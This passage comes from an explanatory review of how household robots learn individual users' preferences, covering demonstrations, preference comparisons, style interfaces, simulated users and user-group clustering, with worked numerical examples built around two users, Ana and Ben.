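Later systems have mostly followed TidyBot in combining a general model with one person's data, including systems that predict which jobs a person wants the robot to do. One of these, TAACo, which Patel and Chernova built from their interviews with older adults, predicted correctly 71% of the time after 40 pieces of feedback. GPT-4 did about as well when both had little feedback, but fell behind as the amount grew. TAACo uses a language model to rate each task, and applies the same ratings to every user. When the researchers replaced these ratings with the participants' own judgements, where available, accuracy rose to 89%, so some of what TAACo treated as shared actually differed between people. For instance, two people may both be particular about cooking but disagree about whether mixing cake batter counts as cooking.

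*PARAssist*, from August 2026, infers a person's preferences without asking for feedback. It observes which tasks they do alone and which they ask the robot to do, has a vision-language model rate the physical and mental demands of each task, and fits a simple statistical model to the difference. If someone keeps asking for help with things on high shelves, the system infers that they would rather not reach up. When that person says "help me with the laundry", it suggests fetching a piece of clothing from the top of the dryer. For someone who avoids bending, it suggests picking up a sock from the floor. In 29 out of 30 trials, at least one of its top two suggestions both fit the person's pattern and helped with the laundry. Without the preference model, none of the suggestions fit the pattern in 7 out of 10 trials for the person who avoided reaching up.

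The researchers staged these scenes and planned the patterns in them, and a study with real users is still to come. The method is promising for Ben because it requires no extra work from him, but like any method that learns only by watching, it can't determine why he doesn't ask for something. If he never asks the robot to put away the glasses, he may enjoy doing it himself, or it may not have occurred to him that the robot could.

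### Screens and real kitchens

Most of these people were arranging pictures. A worker who fills an imaginary fridge never has to find anything in it later, can reach every shelf, and doesn't share it with anyone. The data therefore leaves out some of the reasons people differ at home, and some of the differences it does show may come from careless clicks.

People also accept arrangements that they wouldn't have made. In one of the studies by Abdo and colleagues, 16 people rated every pair of 11 groceries, and a program used their ratings to arrange the groceries on shelves. Only five people accepted the result unchanged, so even a full set of ratings doesn't determine an arrangement. But on average people moved only two objects and left the rest where they were. Some testers even scored NeatNet's arrangement above their own.

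A robot that fails to reproduce Ben's arrangement may therefore still satisfy him, and the 59% in PARSEC probably understates how useful the best method would be. Ramachandruni and Chernova asked 108 other people to judge the predictions. These raters tolerated most variations, but objected when the robot put unrelated things in places with a particular purpose, such as the vegetable drawer. However, they had to work out someone else's wishes from earlier arrangements, and some complained that the wishes weren't clear. The 40 people who compared TidyBot's placements with those of a simpler method were also judging by preferences they had been given. Ben may not agree with strangers that an arrangement is reasonable, and even if he approves of a picture of it, he may change his mind after a week of struggling to find the tea.

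The datasets made on screens also record one person at a time. They can help a robot guess what Ben wants in a home of his own, but they include no housemates, so they can't show how often people who share a kitchen disagree or what they settle for.

For *Robots in the Home*, Cha, Forlizzi and Srinivasa (2015) went to people's homes instead and published a dataset of real kitchens, which they used to predict where a robot should return objects. Where things end up in a real kitchen can depend on short arms, awkward cupboards and other people, which the simulators leave out. But the data have the same problem as Ana's demonstration, because a record of where her glasses are doesn't show whether she wanted them there or the other shelf was full.

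## Laboratory studies with robots and human participants

In a laboratory, Ana can watch the robot repeat a chore she showed it and then ask for changes. Researchers get a record of how she did the chore and another of how she wants the robot to do it. Most of this research concerns how a robot moves, which is hard to judge from a picture of a shelf.

### Tuning an arm's movements

Hertel, Nguyen and Cabrera, working with Reza Azadeh at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, published the study closest to Ana and Ben's case in 2026. They wanted to know whether any single way of moving suits most people and most tasks. Participants showed a robot arm how to do a household task, such as putting dishes in a dishwasher. The arm then performed the task, and the system used several rounds of feedback to estimate how that person wanted it to move. The robot then tried to reuse that preference on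 another task, such as closing the dishwasher.

Tuning a movement means trading one aim against another. Hertel (2022), in *Robot Learning from Demonstration Using Elastic Maps*, described an earlier method that shows how this can work. It represents a movement as a chain of points joined by imaginary springs, and looks for the chain with the lowest total of

distance from the demonstration + *a* × stretching + *b* × bending

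A large *a* makes the path short and a large *b* makes it smooth. If Ana's hand starts and ends at the same height but rises 6 cm in between, the total, ignoring stretching, is (*y* − 6)² + *b* × (2*y*)², where *y* is the robot's height at the midpoint. This is lowest when *y* = 6 / (1 + 4*b*), so the robot rises the full 6 cm when *b* is 0, 3 cm when *b* is 0.25, and 1 cm when *b* is 1.25. The lower path is an improvement if Ana's arm wobbled, but if she was lifting a plate over a row of glasses, the robot will now hit them.

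Any height from 0 to 6 cm is a defensible compromise here, but 8 cm isn't, because it is both further from the demonstration and more sharply bent than 6 cm. The defensible compromises form the Pareto front, the set of movements that can't improve on one aim without getting worse on another. When people are offered only these options, they don't have to judge movements that nobody who shares those aims would choose. Hertel and colleagues first gave ten people a limited set of options and concluded that the front and the researchers' choice of aims were a sound basis for learning preferences. In the larger study, 20 people used a graphical interface to explore the possible movements for several tasks.

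Preferences depended on the task. According to *Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for learning from demonstration*, a news release from the journal's publisher, ELSP, the smoothness people wanted differed significantly between tasks. People also differed from one another, in ways that varied by task. But Hertel and colleagues found some common trends, including a general preference for smooth movement.

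A robot that starts with smooth movements will probably suit Ben better than one that starts with Ana's exact motion, but it will still have to adjust. How much Ben has to correct it depends on how much people's preferences differ, and with 20 participants it is easier to detect differences than to measure their size. By the formula given earlier, the standard error of τ², the spread of people's preferences, would be about 32% of the true value even if each person's preference were known perfectly. The robot was also only an arm, and the tasks were short, so participants may have put up with movements that would annoy them every evening.

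### What people show and what they want

The most important result for learning from demonstration is that "users do not perform demonstrations according to their preferences", as ELSP quotes the researchers. Participants had no overall preference for human-like motion, and they wanted the robot to move much more smoothly than they had in their demonstrations. A robot that clones Ana's behaviour will therefore copy movements that even Ana doesn't want. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem if it assumes that she demonstrated what she likes, because it will then reward jerky movement.

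One likely reason is that guiding a robot arm by hand is awkward. *An Overview of Selected Approaches in Modern Learning from Demonstration* (Azadeh, 2025) describes a writing task in which people's demonstrations succeeded but were undesirably jagged. In another experiment, a robot learned to scoop coffee beans from one bowl into another from five hand-guided demonstrations. Its movements were smooth, unlike the jerky demonstrations, and it spilled nothing, even when the researchers moved the bowl and changed the robot's starting position. However, it transferred fewer beans than the person had, so if Ana wants the bowl full, some of that smoothness came at the expense of the task goal.

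If the arm causes the jerkiness, it should affect nearly everyone who teaches the robot. The robot could then learn from Ana and other people that users want smoother movements than they demonstrate, and correct Ben's first demonstration to match. This knowledge of how people err may apply to Ben even where Ana's preferences don't. But the robot can't learn it from demonstrations alone. A jerky recording could equally come from someone who likes jerky movement or someone struggling with a heavy arm, so someone has to see the robot's version and choose between it and the recording.

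People also misjudge what they do with machines they use every day, so clumsiness can't be the whole explanation. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?*, found that people tended to prefer a significantly more defensive driving style than their own, but thought it was the way they drove. Their preferences also depended on the driving situation. So if the robot asks Ana whether to do a chore "your way", she may say yes and mean a gentler way than the one she uses.

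A demonstration may also not cover every situation the robot later faces. Bıyık (2021) gives the example of an autonomous car that learns from its owner's driving and later meets an aggressive driver, who behaves unlike anyone in the demonstrations. The car drives as its owner showed it and has an accident. The owner presumably wanted to avoid accidents, but the demonstrations didn't show how much that mattered.

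The usual remedy is to follow the demonstration with questions. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) introduced DemPref, a system that starts with a single demonstration and then asks the person to choose among different movements. The robot gets a rough estimate of what the person wants from the demonstration and refines it with the answers. In the user study, each person trained a robot both with DemPref, using one demonstration and 15 questions, and with a standard method of inverse reinforcement learning. Participants gave their demonstrations through a keyboard, which is a clumsy way to steer an arm, so the test suited a method that doesn't rely on good demonstrations. They thought the robot learned their preferences better with DemPref. But 15 questions is a lot for Ben to answer about putting away a glass.

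Seeing alternatives can also make what people want from a robot more alike. Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2019), in *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning*, asked people to set rules for where a robot could drive while it moved material around an industrial site. The system then showed them other solutions that broke some of the rules but improved the robot's performance. Nearly everybody accepted some of these, and the participants' rules became more alike. Revising the rules improved performance most for the participants whose original rules had reduced it most.

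Some of the differences between Ana and Ben may therefore reflect weaker preferences than they seem to. If each has only seen their own way of loading a dishwasher, their demonstrations will differ even where neither would mind the other's method. In a factory, however, everyone can agree that faster is better, so a gain in efficiency gives people a good reason to give up a rule. Storing glasses upside down is no faster or slower than storing them upright, so Ana may keep her habit even after seeing the alternative.

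### One person's preferences in another task

If Ben has to teach the robot his preferences separately for every chore, it will take him a long time. Heramb Nemlekar and co-authors looked for a way for a robot to learn a person's preferences from one simple task and reuse them in a complex one. Nemlekar's *Simplifying Robot Personalization* summarises an assembly experiment in which the simple task had six steps and took about four minutes. The complex task, building a model airplane, had 17 steps and took about nine minutes.

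The two tasks involve different parts, so the robot can't reuse the sequence of actions. It describes each action by features that apply to both tasks, such as whether the person has to switch tools or pick up a new part, and how much physical or mental effort the action takes. During the simple task, the person asks the robot for parts, and the robot uses inverse reinforcement learning to find weights for these features that would explain the order of the requests. One user, for example, kept the same tool for as long as possible and started with the easiest actions. The robot then uses the weights to predict the person's next action on the airplane and reaches for the part before the person asks. If it guesses wrong, it adjusts the weights based on the person's feedback.

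The transferred weights predicted people's actions better than equal weights for all the features. Compared with a robot that only followed commands, one that fetched parts in advance also reduced the time people spent waiting, and people found it more fluent to work with.

The choice of simple task matters a good deal. Nemlekar illustrates this with a navigation problem in which people care about both time and money, and the point is easy to see with some invented numbers. Give a minute the weight *w* and a dollar the weight 1 − *w*. In the task that matters, a toll road saves 10 minutes and costs $10, so a person will take it if *w* is above 0.5. To predict the choice, the robot first watches the person make a simpler one:

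| Simpler task | Who takes the faster road | What it reveals about the $10 toll |
|---|---|---|
| Saves 10 minutes, costs nothing | Everyone | Nothing |
| Saves 10 minutes, costs $30 | People with *w* above 0.75 | Those who pay $30 will pay $10, but those who refuse might do either |
| Saves 5 minutes, costs $5 | People with *w* above 0.5 | Exactly who will pay |

The simpler task only has to divide people at the same weights as the real task does, not reveal each person's exact weights. Nemlekar's measure of similarity takes the weights consistent with a person's behaviour in the simpler task and gives the share of them that would produce the same behaviour in the real task. For a person who refuses the $30 toll, that share is two-thirds (0 to 0.5, out of 0 to 0.75) if all weights are equally likely. For the assembly study, the researchers generated several simple tasks by computer and chose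 the shortest one that was similar enough by this measure.

This result and Hertel and colleagues' finding can both hold, though they seem opposed. Nemlekar's tasks were both assemblies, and the researchers picked one to resemble the other. Putting a plate in a rack and pushing a door shut, as in Hertel's study, are much less alike. The two projects also measured different things. A dislike of switching tools can apply to any job that uses tools, whereas the right amount of smoothness depends on what the robot is holding. Azadeh similarly points out that when a robot reaches for something, its hand's final position matters, while in handwriting the shape of the path matters more than its position on the page.

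The tests also set different standards. Weights from one task can predict another better than equal weights do, even if the person's preferences changed significantly between the two. Suppose that the smoothness a person wants, on a scale from 0 to 10, is the sum of four terms:

smoothness = average + task + person + (person and task together)

Ana wants 6 for dishes and 3 for the door. Ben wants 9 for dishes, and the robot doesn't yet know what he wants for the door. If the last term is zero, the robot can estimate this from Ben's preference for dishes and the difference between Ana's two preferences. Ana's preference is 3 lower for the door than for dishes, so Ben's should be 3 lower too, which gives 6. This estimate accounts for both the task and the person, whereas reusing Ben's 9 or Ana's 3 would account for only one of them. In that case, Ana's data help the robot with Ben even though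 her own preferences would suit him badly for both tasks.

But if Ben likes to push the dishwasher door until it clicks, he may want only 2. The combined estimate is then off by 4, while copying Ana would have been off by 1. Hertel and colleagues found that people differ in different ways from task to task, which suggests that the last term isn't zero. The robot can use the combined estimate as a first guess, but it should check with Ben before relying on it.

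Nemlekar's comparison also leaves open how personal the transferred preferences are, because equal weights don't represent a typical person, who may well hate switching tools. If nearly everyone does, weights learned from Ben will predict his actions on the airplane better than equal weights do, but so would weights learned from Ana. A study could test this by using Ana's weights from the simple task to predict Ben's actions in the complex one, and comparing the accuracy with that of his own weights.

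### Learning the shared reward and the personal one together

Chen and colleagues use reward network distillation to find what different ways of doing the same task have in common, whereas Nemlekar carries one person's preferences across tasks. They were partly motivated by earlier work on commercial airline pilots, who flew the same prescribed plan so differently that it was more practical to learn from a single recording and discard the rest. Their method is meant to use all the recordings.

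The method starts with demonstrations grouped by strategy. In tennis, for example, one player may rush to the net after serving while another stays at the back and returns everything. Two people can share a strategy, and one person can demonstrate several, so the groups needn't correspond to individuals. Each strategy's total reward, R_i, is again the shared task reward, R_0, plus a weighted reward specific to that strategy, and training goes through a cycle for each strategy.

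1. The robot acts according to its current policy for that strategy, which is poor at first.

2. The system compares the robot's actions with the recorded ones. For each action in its situation, it estimates the probability that the action came from the person as

   *D* = exp(R_i) / (exp(R_i) + *π*)

   where *π* is the probability that the robot would take that action. If the reward is 0 and the robot would take the action a quarter of the time, *D* is 1 / 1.25, or 0.8.

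3. The system adjusts the reward to tell the person's actions from the robot's more accurately. Actions that the person takes more often than the robot gain reward, and actions that the robot overuses lose it.

4. The robot practises with the new reward, which makes its behaviour more like the person's, and the cycle begins again. At the end, *D* should be close to one half, because the system can no longer tell them apart.

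These steps alone would produce a separate reward for every strategy and teach the robot nothing about what they share. The penalty described earlier prevents this. During the third step, the system subtracts the average difference between R_i and R_0, which pushes whatever the strategies share into the task network. (In machine learning, "distillation" means training one network to reproduce what others have learned.)

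In a simple example, three people each give 10 points for unbroken glasses. Two of them give 2 points for placing glasses upside down, and the third, Ben, gives −2. The penalty is applied directly to these weights to keep the sums simple. If the system treats all the weights as personal, the penalty is 36. If it puts 10 and 2 into the task reward, only Ben's difference of −4 remains personal, so the penalty is 4, the lowest possible. The method correctly makes keeping glasses unbroken part of the task, but it also includes a majority habit, so a fourth person would get upside-down glasses by default.

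The penalty is based on the assumption that people care more about completing the task than about doing it in their own style. That is plausible for table tennis, where everyone agrees that the ball has to go over the net. It is less plausible in a kitchen, where people may care more about how the robot handles a favourite cup than about whether it finishes the washing-up.

Separating the task reward from the strategy reward could still save Ben a lot of work, because a robot that keeps the task reward fixed has to learn only his strategy reward. A penalty on the strategy reward stops the robot from overfitting to a few demonstrations. But Ben still has to give demonstrations, and if people don't demonstrate what they want, the robot will learn his clumsiness as part of his personal strategy.

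### Clicking on a style

Ben could skip the demonstration if the robot offered him a choice of styles. *PECAN* (Nemlekar, Ramirez Sanchez and Losey, 2025) presents an interface for this. The robot learns both the tasks and the range of styles from other people's demonstrations. A new user sees a map on which each point stands for a style and clicks on one, and the robot then applies that style to every task it has learned.

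Suppose that the robot can place a cup in front of someone and pour coffee into it. Some of the demonstrators took the shortest path and others made a wide detour to keep the arm away from the person. One neural network, the task encoder, examines each recording and reduces it to a choice between the two tasks, written as [0, 1] or [1, 0]. Another, the style encoder, reduces it to a position on the map, with each coordinate between −1 and 1. A third network, the decoder, takes the task and the position and tries to rebuild the recorded movement. Training minimises

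the sum of (recorded movement − rebuilt movement)²

Here too, fitting the data isn't enough to make the map consistent across tasks. The map could have −1 stand for "close to the person" when the robot places a cup and for "far away" when it pours. The decoder receives the task as an input, so it could still rebuild every recording perfectly. But if Ben clicked on −1, the robot would carry the cup close to him and then pour the coffee at arm's length. Flipping the scale for one task doesn't change the training score, so more recordings of the same kind won't prevent this.

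Nemlekar and colleagues solve this with a small number of labels. A human teacher marks a few recordings from different tasks as similar in style, and another network is trained to predict those labels from the recordings' positions on the map. This teaches the style encoder to put similar styles in the same place whatever the task. If the teacher labels the extremes, such as the most direct and the most roundabout paths, these end up in the corners and leave the space between them for intermediate styles. Nobody has to score a style numerically, which people find difficult. But the labels depend on which movements the teacher considers similar, and Ben may disagree with those choices.

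With PECAN, the user picks a style directly, while other systems usually infer it from a series of choices. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026) work with users' rankings of a robot's trajectories, gestures or voices. They point out that research on such rankings has mostly tried to ask fewer questions or make the final estimate more accurate, and has neglected what users expect of the process.

Nemlekar and colleagues tested the PECAN interface against leading alternatives in two user studies, one with a robot arm and one with simulated driving. Participants found it easier to personalise the robot with PECAN, preferred it overall, and described it as more consistent and intuitive. These advantages grew as they gained experience with it. In a summary, Nemlekar reports fewer attempts, smaller errors in the resulting behaviour and better ratings than with a system that learned from people's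 choices. One of the reported differences, apparently in the number of attempts, was a factor of 12.

The interface suits people like Ben who don't demonstrate what they want, because they can click, watch the result and click again. But it works for him only if somebody has demonstrated styles on either side of the one he wants. If all the teachers kept the robot at least half a metre away, the map has no reliable point for someone who is happy to have the robot closer.

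PECAN also relies on the idea that styles carry over between tasks. Nemlekar and colleagues cite research in which people favoured similar ways of navigating across different search and rescue scenarios. The results from Lowell suggest that styles won't always carry over between household movements, so Ben may want different amounts of smoothness for plates and the door. He could click once for each task, which would still be far less work than demonstrating each one. But the robot should treat his first click as a starting point for the other tasks, and the studies of PECAN don't show how often people would want to change that setting.

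### Asking for a bit more pressure

Some people would rather talk to a robot than click on a map. Many robots already take spoken or written instructions, but their training data may describe a movement only as "gentle" or "firm". If Ben asks such a robot to wipe the table a bit more firmly, it may switch straight to its firmest wipe. *TacStyle*, published in June 2026, lets the user give the robot a sentence instead of clicking, and needs descriptions for only two opposite styles.

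As in PECAN, an encoder turns each recorded movement into a style value, which the policy uses together with what the robot senses. The policy learns to reproduce the recorded actions, and it can do this only if the style value tells it which way of doing the task to reproduce. An additional penalty arranges the values along a scale:

(difference between two style values − *β* × difference between the two movements)²

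The difference between two movements is the average distance between the robot's sensor readings at matching moments. The system learns *β* along with everything else. The penalty is smallest when the distance between movements on the scale is proportional to the difference between them.

Suppose the robot has learned five equally spaced wiping pressures, which sit at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on a well-ordered scale. A general language model (the researchers mention GPT-4) receives the two ends of the scale, their descriptions, the current value and the user's request. If the current value is 0.25 and Ben asks for a bit more pressure, the model might choose 0.35. The model supplies only a general estimate of how much "a bit more" is, and the penalty makes sure that a small change in the number produces a small change in the movement. Without the penalty, the encoder could have put the five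 pressures at 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 1, and the same step of 0.1 would raise the pressure from the second level to above the fourth.

The researchers tested this in simulation with an arm that wiped a table with a cloth, collecting 30 demonstrations at five heights because a lower arm presses harder. They also collected 15 demonstrations of a real robot arm and a person folding a T-shirt together, with the cloth at three degrees of tightness depending on where the robot held it. TacStyle matched the requested styles more precisely than a comparison system that used a pretrained vision-language model to feed the instruction directly into the robot's policy. The comparison system's training data included descriptions of the in-between styles, while TacStyle's did not.

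The two experiments treat a preference as a single quantity, such as the height of the arm, so they test whether the robot can perform a task in a given style more than whether people know which style they want. Pressure is a convenient case because it varies along a single scale. But Ben might also want the robot to press harder on stains and more softly near the edge of the table, which a single number can't describe.

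TacStyle also interprets words the same way for everyone. When Ana asks for a bit more pressure, she may want 50% more, while Ben may want a barely noticeable change, and the language model will treat both requests alike unless it is told who is speaking. Ben can correct the robot by saying "less", as he would with a person. The robot could then store how much he means by "a bit", which it can't learn from Ana.

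## Experiments with simulated users

Researchers know what a simulated user wants because they wrote its preference themselves. When a real person rates a robot's work in a laboratory, they cannot check the rating against what the person really wants. A scripted user is a short program that uses a formula to score anything the robot does and to answer the robot's questions.

Simulated users make it possible to measure how much worse a robot serves one person when it was trained for another. Suppose Ana's script gives quietness a weight of 0.8 and speed a weight of 0.2, and Ben's script does the reverse. A robot trained for Ana scores 0.9 for quietness and 0.4 for speed, so its weighted score is 0.80 for her and 0.50 for him. A robot trained for Ben, scoring 0.4 for quietness and 0.9 for speed, would have a weighted score of 0.80 for him. Ben's score is therefore 0.30 lower with Ana's robot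 than with his own.

Scripts also answer thousands of questions for free, which is the main reason researchers use them. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they are a fair substitute for people. A simulated two-legged figure learned to stand, walk and run from 1,000 comparisons between pairs of clips. Either a script chose the better clip using the task's official score, or 50 people judged each pair and the majority decided. The results were nearly identical until the last of ten rounds of questions. After that round, the figure that learned to stand from people's answers reached 61% of the performance of one trained directly on the official score, compared with 96% for the script. For walking, it reached 80% with people's answers and 91% with the script's.

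Metcalf and colleagues think people struggled to choose between clips once they all looked fairly good. But the official score also favours the scripted user, because the script used that score to choose its answers. The "walk" that people taught was a run, with both feet off the ground, and they may have been happy with it. *Preference Transformer* (2023) also reports that some methods did better with scripted teachers than with real ones on easy tasks, and warns that such tests "can generate misleading information". Scripted users are therefore more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how satisfied Ben will be.

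### A user vector from a few comparisons

Poddar and colleagues designed variational preference learning in 2024 to replace the pooled reward model that failed in their maze. As in NeatNet, an encoder turns a few examples from one person, here comparisons, into a user vector, *z*. The reward model then uses *z* as well as the situation it has to score, so the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

P(A over B | *z*) = exp(r(A, *z*)) / (exp(r(A, *z*)) + exp(r(B, *z*)))

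Suppose *z* is a single number, and the reward is *z* for an upside-down glass and −*z* for an upright one. If the encoder gives Ana a *z* of 1.5 and Ben a *z* of −1.5, the model predicts that she has a 95% chance of choosing upside down and he has a 5% chance. A pooled model would have to predict 50% for both.

The encoder doesn't commit itself to one vector. It produces a range of plausible ones, *q*, which should be wide after two answers and narrower after ten. Training maximises the following, averaged over users:

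average of log P(the user's choices | *z*) − *β* × KL(*q* ‖ *p*)

The first part is highest when vectors drawn from *q* predict the person's choices well. In the second part, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far *q* is from a common starting distribution *p*. It works like the penalty in NeatNet, which kept people's vectors near a common centre. The encoder needs the answers grouped by person, but it doesn't need anyone's age, name or type.

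The robot's policy also takes *z* as an input. During training, the system draws many values of *z*, scores the robot's recorded movements with the reward for each value, and trains a single policy to do well on all of these rewards. When Ben arrives, he answers between 2 and 16 comparisons, and the encoder uses his answers to work out his vector, which is his personal component. The robot can then start without further training of the networks, which are the shared skill.

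Training one policy on many people's rewards causes a problem because the rewards can be on different scales. Comparisons depend only on differences in reward, so rewards of 100 and 50 for two places explain a choice exactly as well as 50 and 0. If someone always makes the same choice, a gap of 100 also explains it practically as well as a gap of 10. The rewards learned for Ana may therefore be ten times larger than Ben's, and the shared policy can improve mainly for her.

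Poddar and colleagues solved this by replacing each reward with a probability:

new reward of *s* = average chance that the user would choose *s* over other situations in the data

The new reward always lies between 0 and 1. If Ana's rewards for three shelves are 100, 50 and 0, and Ben's are 10, 5 and 0, both sets become almost exactly 1, 0.5 and 0. In the maze, this method worked better than dividing each person's rewards by the largest reward anyone had, or by that person's average, which did very badly. The new reward is again a Borda count, but it is calculated within one person's preferences rather than across many people's, so it isn't unfair to a minority. It would still be a poor basis for dividing a shared shelf, because it largely hides how strongly each person feels.

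### Which questions to ask

Some questions don't help the robot tell users apart. If it asks whether Ben prefers whole glasses to broken ones, he will give the same answer as Ana would. But if half of all users want their glasses upside down and half want them upright, the robot can ask Ben which he prefers and learn from one answer which group he is in.

The system can use the encoder to find such questions automatically. It draws many candidate sets of two to eight questions and runs the encoder on every possible pattern of answers to each set (4 patterns for two questions, 256 for eight). It then picks the set whose answers should reveal the most about the user vector. Poddar and colleagues needed half as many questions chosen this way as random ones to reach the same performance, and in some cases about two did as well as eight random ones.

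The system chooses its questions once, after training, so every new user gets the same short questionnaire. A person would probably base the second question on Ben's first answer. The system also chooses from comparisons already in the dataset, so the answers can't show that Ben cares about something no one thought to include.

### Where the bowl goes

Two of the tests took place in a simulated home. In one, a mobile robot had to pick up a bowl and take it to one of five places, including a desk, a coffee table and a sofa. Each of five scripted users ranked the places in a random order. Most of them ranked the desk first, so the pooled model preferred the desk for everyone. The robot with user vectors usually found the right place for each user, and it still clearly outperformed the pooled model when Poddar and colleagues raised the number of users to 100.

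The robot only has to put the bowl in the user's favourite place, so there are only five possible right answers across the hundred users, even though five places can be ranked in 120 ways.

In the other test, the robot had to put away kitchen objects such as a spoon and a bowl. Some users sorted them by material, with metal apart from plastic, and others by function, with tableware apart from cooking tools. The pooled model correctly placed the objects that both groups put in the same place. For the rest, it followed one way of sorting and got the other group's objects wrong. With user vectors, the robot could follow either way of sorting. It became more accurate as users answered more questions, because a randomly chosen question was often about an object that everyone put in the same place, and the answer didn't show how that user sorted.

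This result is encouraging for Ben because the robot learned from other people that objects can be sorted by material or function, and needed only his answers to find out which he uses. But the test was easy in some respects. The robot could already drive and grasp, so it had only one decision to make, and its users never changed their minds. If Ben sorts his kitchen by how often he uses things, no vector learned from these users describes him.

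### When the vector goes unused

Kim and Kim (2026) later found, in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that the method's encoder can end up giving everybody practically the same vector. The reward model then ignores the vector and behaves like a pooled model, although it still looks personalised from the outside.

They tested this with chatbot answers instead of robots. On data from four types of scripted user, the vector became useless at every setting of *β* they tried, and the model predicted about 57% of choices correctly, the same as pooling. Poddar and colleagues had reported 61% on similar data, against 53% for pooling, but with a smaller and older language model. The size of the model may explain the difference. On a simple set of choices between pets, Kim and Kim got 99.7% with a language model of 3 billion parameters but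 only 75.3% with one of 8 billion. A powerful reward model can fit the choices reasonably well using only the options, and training then does little to make it use a noisy vector.

Kim and Kim test for the problem by reversing all of a user's answers and running the encoder again. The vector should roughly change sign, because the reversed answers represent someone with the opposite preferences, but in a failed system it stays the same. By training the encoder to pass this test and making two changes to the networks, they raised accuracy on the four types to about 62%.

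The problem is worse when each person has given only a few answers. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) considers systems that keep each person's data on their own device, as a household robot might for privacy. With so little data on each device, the estimated vectors vary a lot and training becomes unstable. The paper proposes starting each user from a summary of the other users' vectors, so the method still uses information from other people even though it keeps their data separate.

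### One policy, a few, or one each

Instead of using user vectors, a company that sells robots could sort its customers into a few groups and train one policy for each group. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) defends this as a compromise, arguing that a separate reward model for every user is impractical and a single one for everybody is not optimal.

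The shelf heights from the theory section show when the compromise pays. Suppose 30 people fall into three groups of ten. Their preferred heights vary by 10 cm overall but by only 4 cm within a group, and a single example from anyone is typically off by 15 cm. If the robot knows who belongs to which group, its typical error is roughly as follows:

| What the robot learns | 1 example per person | 25 examples per person |
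|---|---|---|
| One height for everyone | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| One height for each group | 6 cm | 4 cm |
| One height for each person | 15 cm | 3 cm |

With one example per person, setting a separate height for each person works worst, because each height reflects mostly noise. Setting one height per group works better because the errors of its ten members partly cancel out. From about 13 examples per person, separate heights work best, because the noise has averaged out and a shared height still ignores the differences within each group.

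A fourth option, not shown in the table, is to start from the average and move towards each person's own examples, as the hierarchical model does. Its error would be between 8 and 9 cm with one example and just under 3 cm with 25. So part of the problem with separate models is that they use nothing from other people's examples.

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of the trade-off. As the number of groups increases, one part of the paper's limit on the total error grows because each group has less data, and another part shrinks because the people in each group are more alike.

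They also studied models that share a set of features but give each person their own weights. For a new user, leaving out constants and logarithms, the robot falls short of the best policy by at most about

√(*a* / (*N* × *n*) + *k* / *n*)

Here *N* is the number of earlier users, *n* is the number of answers per person, *a* reflects how complicated the shared features are, and *k* is the number of personal weights. Enough data from Ana and others can make the first term arbitrarily small, but they don't affect the second term, which depends on Ben's own answers. Park and colleagues also proved that no method can reduce the error below about √(*k*/*n*) in the worst case. Once the robot has learned the shared features, Ben therefore has to answer four times as many questions to halve the remaining error. Other people's data keep *k* small, because without shared features Ben would need a weight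 for everything the robot can sense. The proof assumes that the earlier users differed from one another in every direction that matters.

### Grouping people while learning what they want

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for learning the groups and their rewards together, called preference-based reward clustering (PREC). Users mark each clip as good or bad instead of comparing clips, and different users may see different clips.

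PREC first trains a shared encoder on everyone's clips to predict, from what the robot is doing now, how its position and speed will change in the next moment. This teaches the encoder which aspects of a movement matter physically, and because this training doesn't use the marks, careless answers can't affect it. PREC then freezes the encoder and builds a small reward model on top of it for each of *K* groups, a number the company chooses.

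After that, PREC alternates between two steps. In the assignment step, it calculates how probable each user's marks are under each group's reward, and moves the user to the group whose reward makes them most probable. Suppose that one group's reward gives each of Ben's marks a probability of 0.6 and another's gives each a probability of 0.7. One mark only slightly favors the second group, but 50 marks favor it by (0.7/0.6)⁵⁰, or about 2,200 to 1, if both groups were equally likely at the start. Choosing among a few existing rewards thus takes much less data than learning a new one from scratch.

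In the fitting step, PREC retrains each group's reward on its members' marks, which have a weight of 1. The leak gives marks from everyone else a weight of 0.05 instead of 0. With 30 users who give 50 marks each, a group of two has 100 marks from its members and the equivalent of 70 more from the other 28 people. A group of ten has 500 from its members and the equivalent of only 50 more from everyone else. The leak therefore mostly helps small groups, which might otherwise fit their few marks too closely and then attract the wrong members. The two steps never make the overall fit worse, and Kim and colleagues proved that the process settles, though not necessarily on the best possible grouping. Finally, the system trains one policy for each group.

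### What the groups achieved

The tests used four simulated walking and running robots. Each of the 30 scripted users judged clips by three features, such as steady posture, regular steps and saving energy, with a fixed weight for each. The weights added up to 1, and a user marked a clip as good if its weighted score was above 0.5.

To make the scripts more like people, Kim and colleagues added mistakes. Some marks were wrong, some reflected mainly the end of the clip, and others were missing or undecided. The mistakes changed 16% of the marks in one version and 28% in another.

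The researchers first tested how well each method grouped the users, using 50 marks per user. They used the silhouette score, which compares how far users are from members of their own group with how far they are from the nearest other group. It ranges from −1 to 1, and higher is better. Because the users were scripts, the researchers could measure these distances between the true weights. With five groups, PREC scored 0.54 and the next best method scored 0.27. The other method had an unfair advantage, since it was given the three features and only had to estimate each user's weights before grouping similar users. It still did worse because estimates from one user's marks are unreliable, and their errors carry over into the grouping. With two groups, PREC scored 0.64 and the other method 0.62, so the simpler method was almost as good for a coarse division.

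The more important test was how well the resulting policies served the users. In this test, each user gave 50 or 100 marks, depending on the machine. Kim and colleagues measured the users' average satisfaction, the geometric mean (which ranks outcomes as Nash's product does), and the average among the worst-off 30% (nine of the 30 users). When the marks contained no mistakes, PREC with three or five groups did best on all three measures on all four machines. It mostly kept its lead when the researchers added mistakes.

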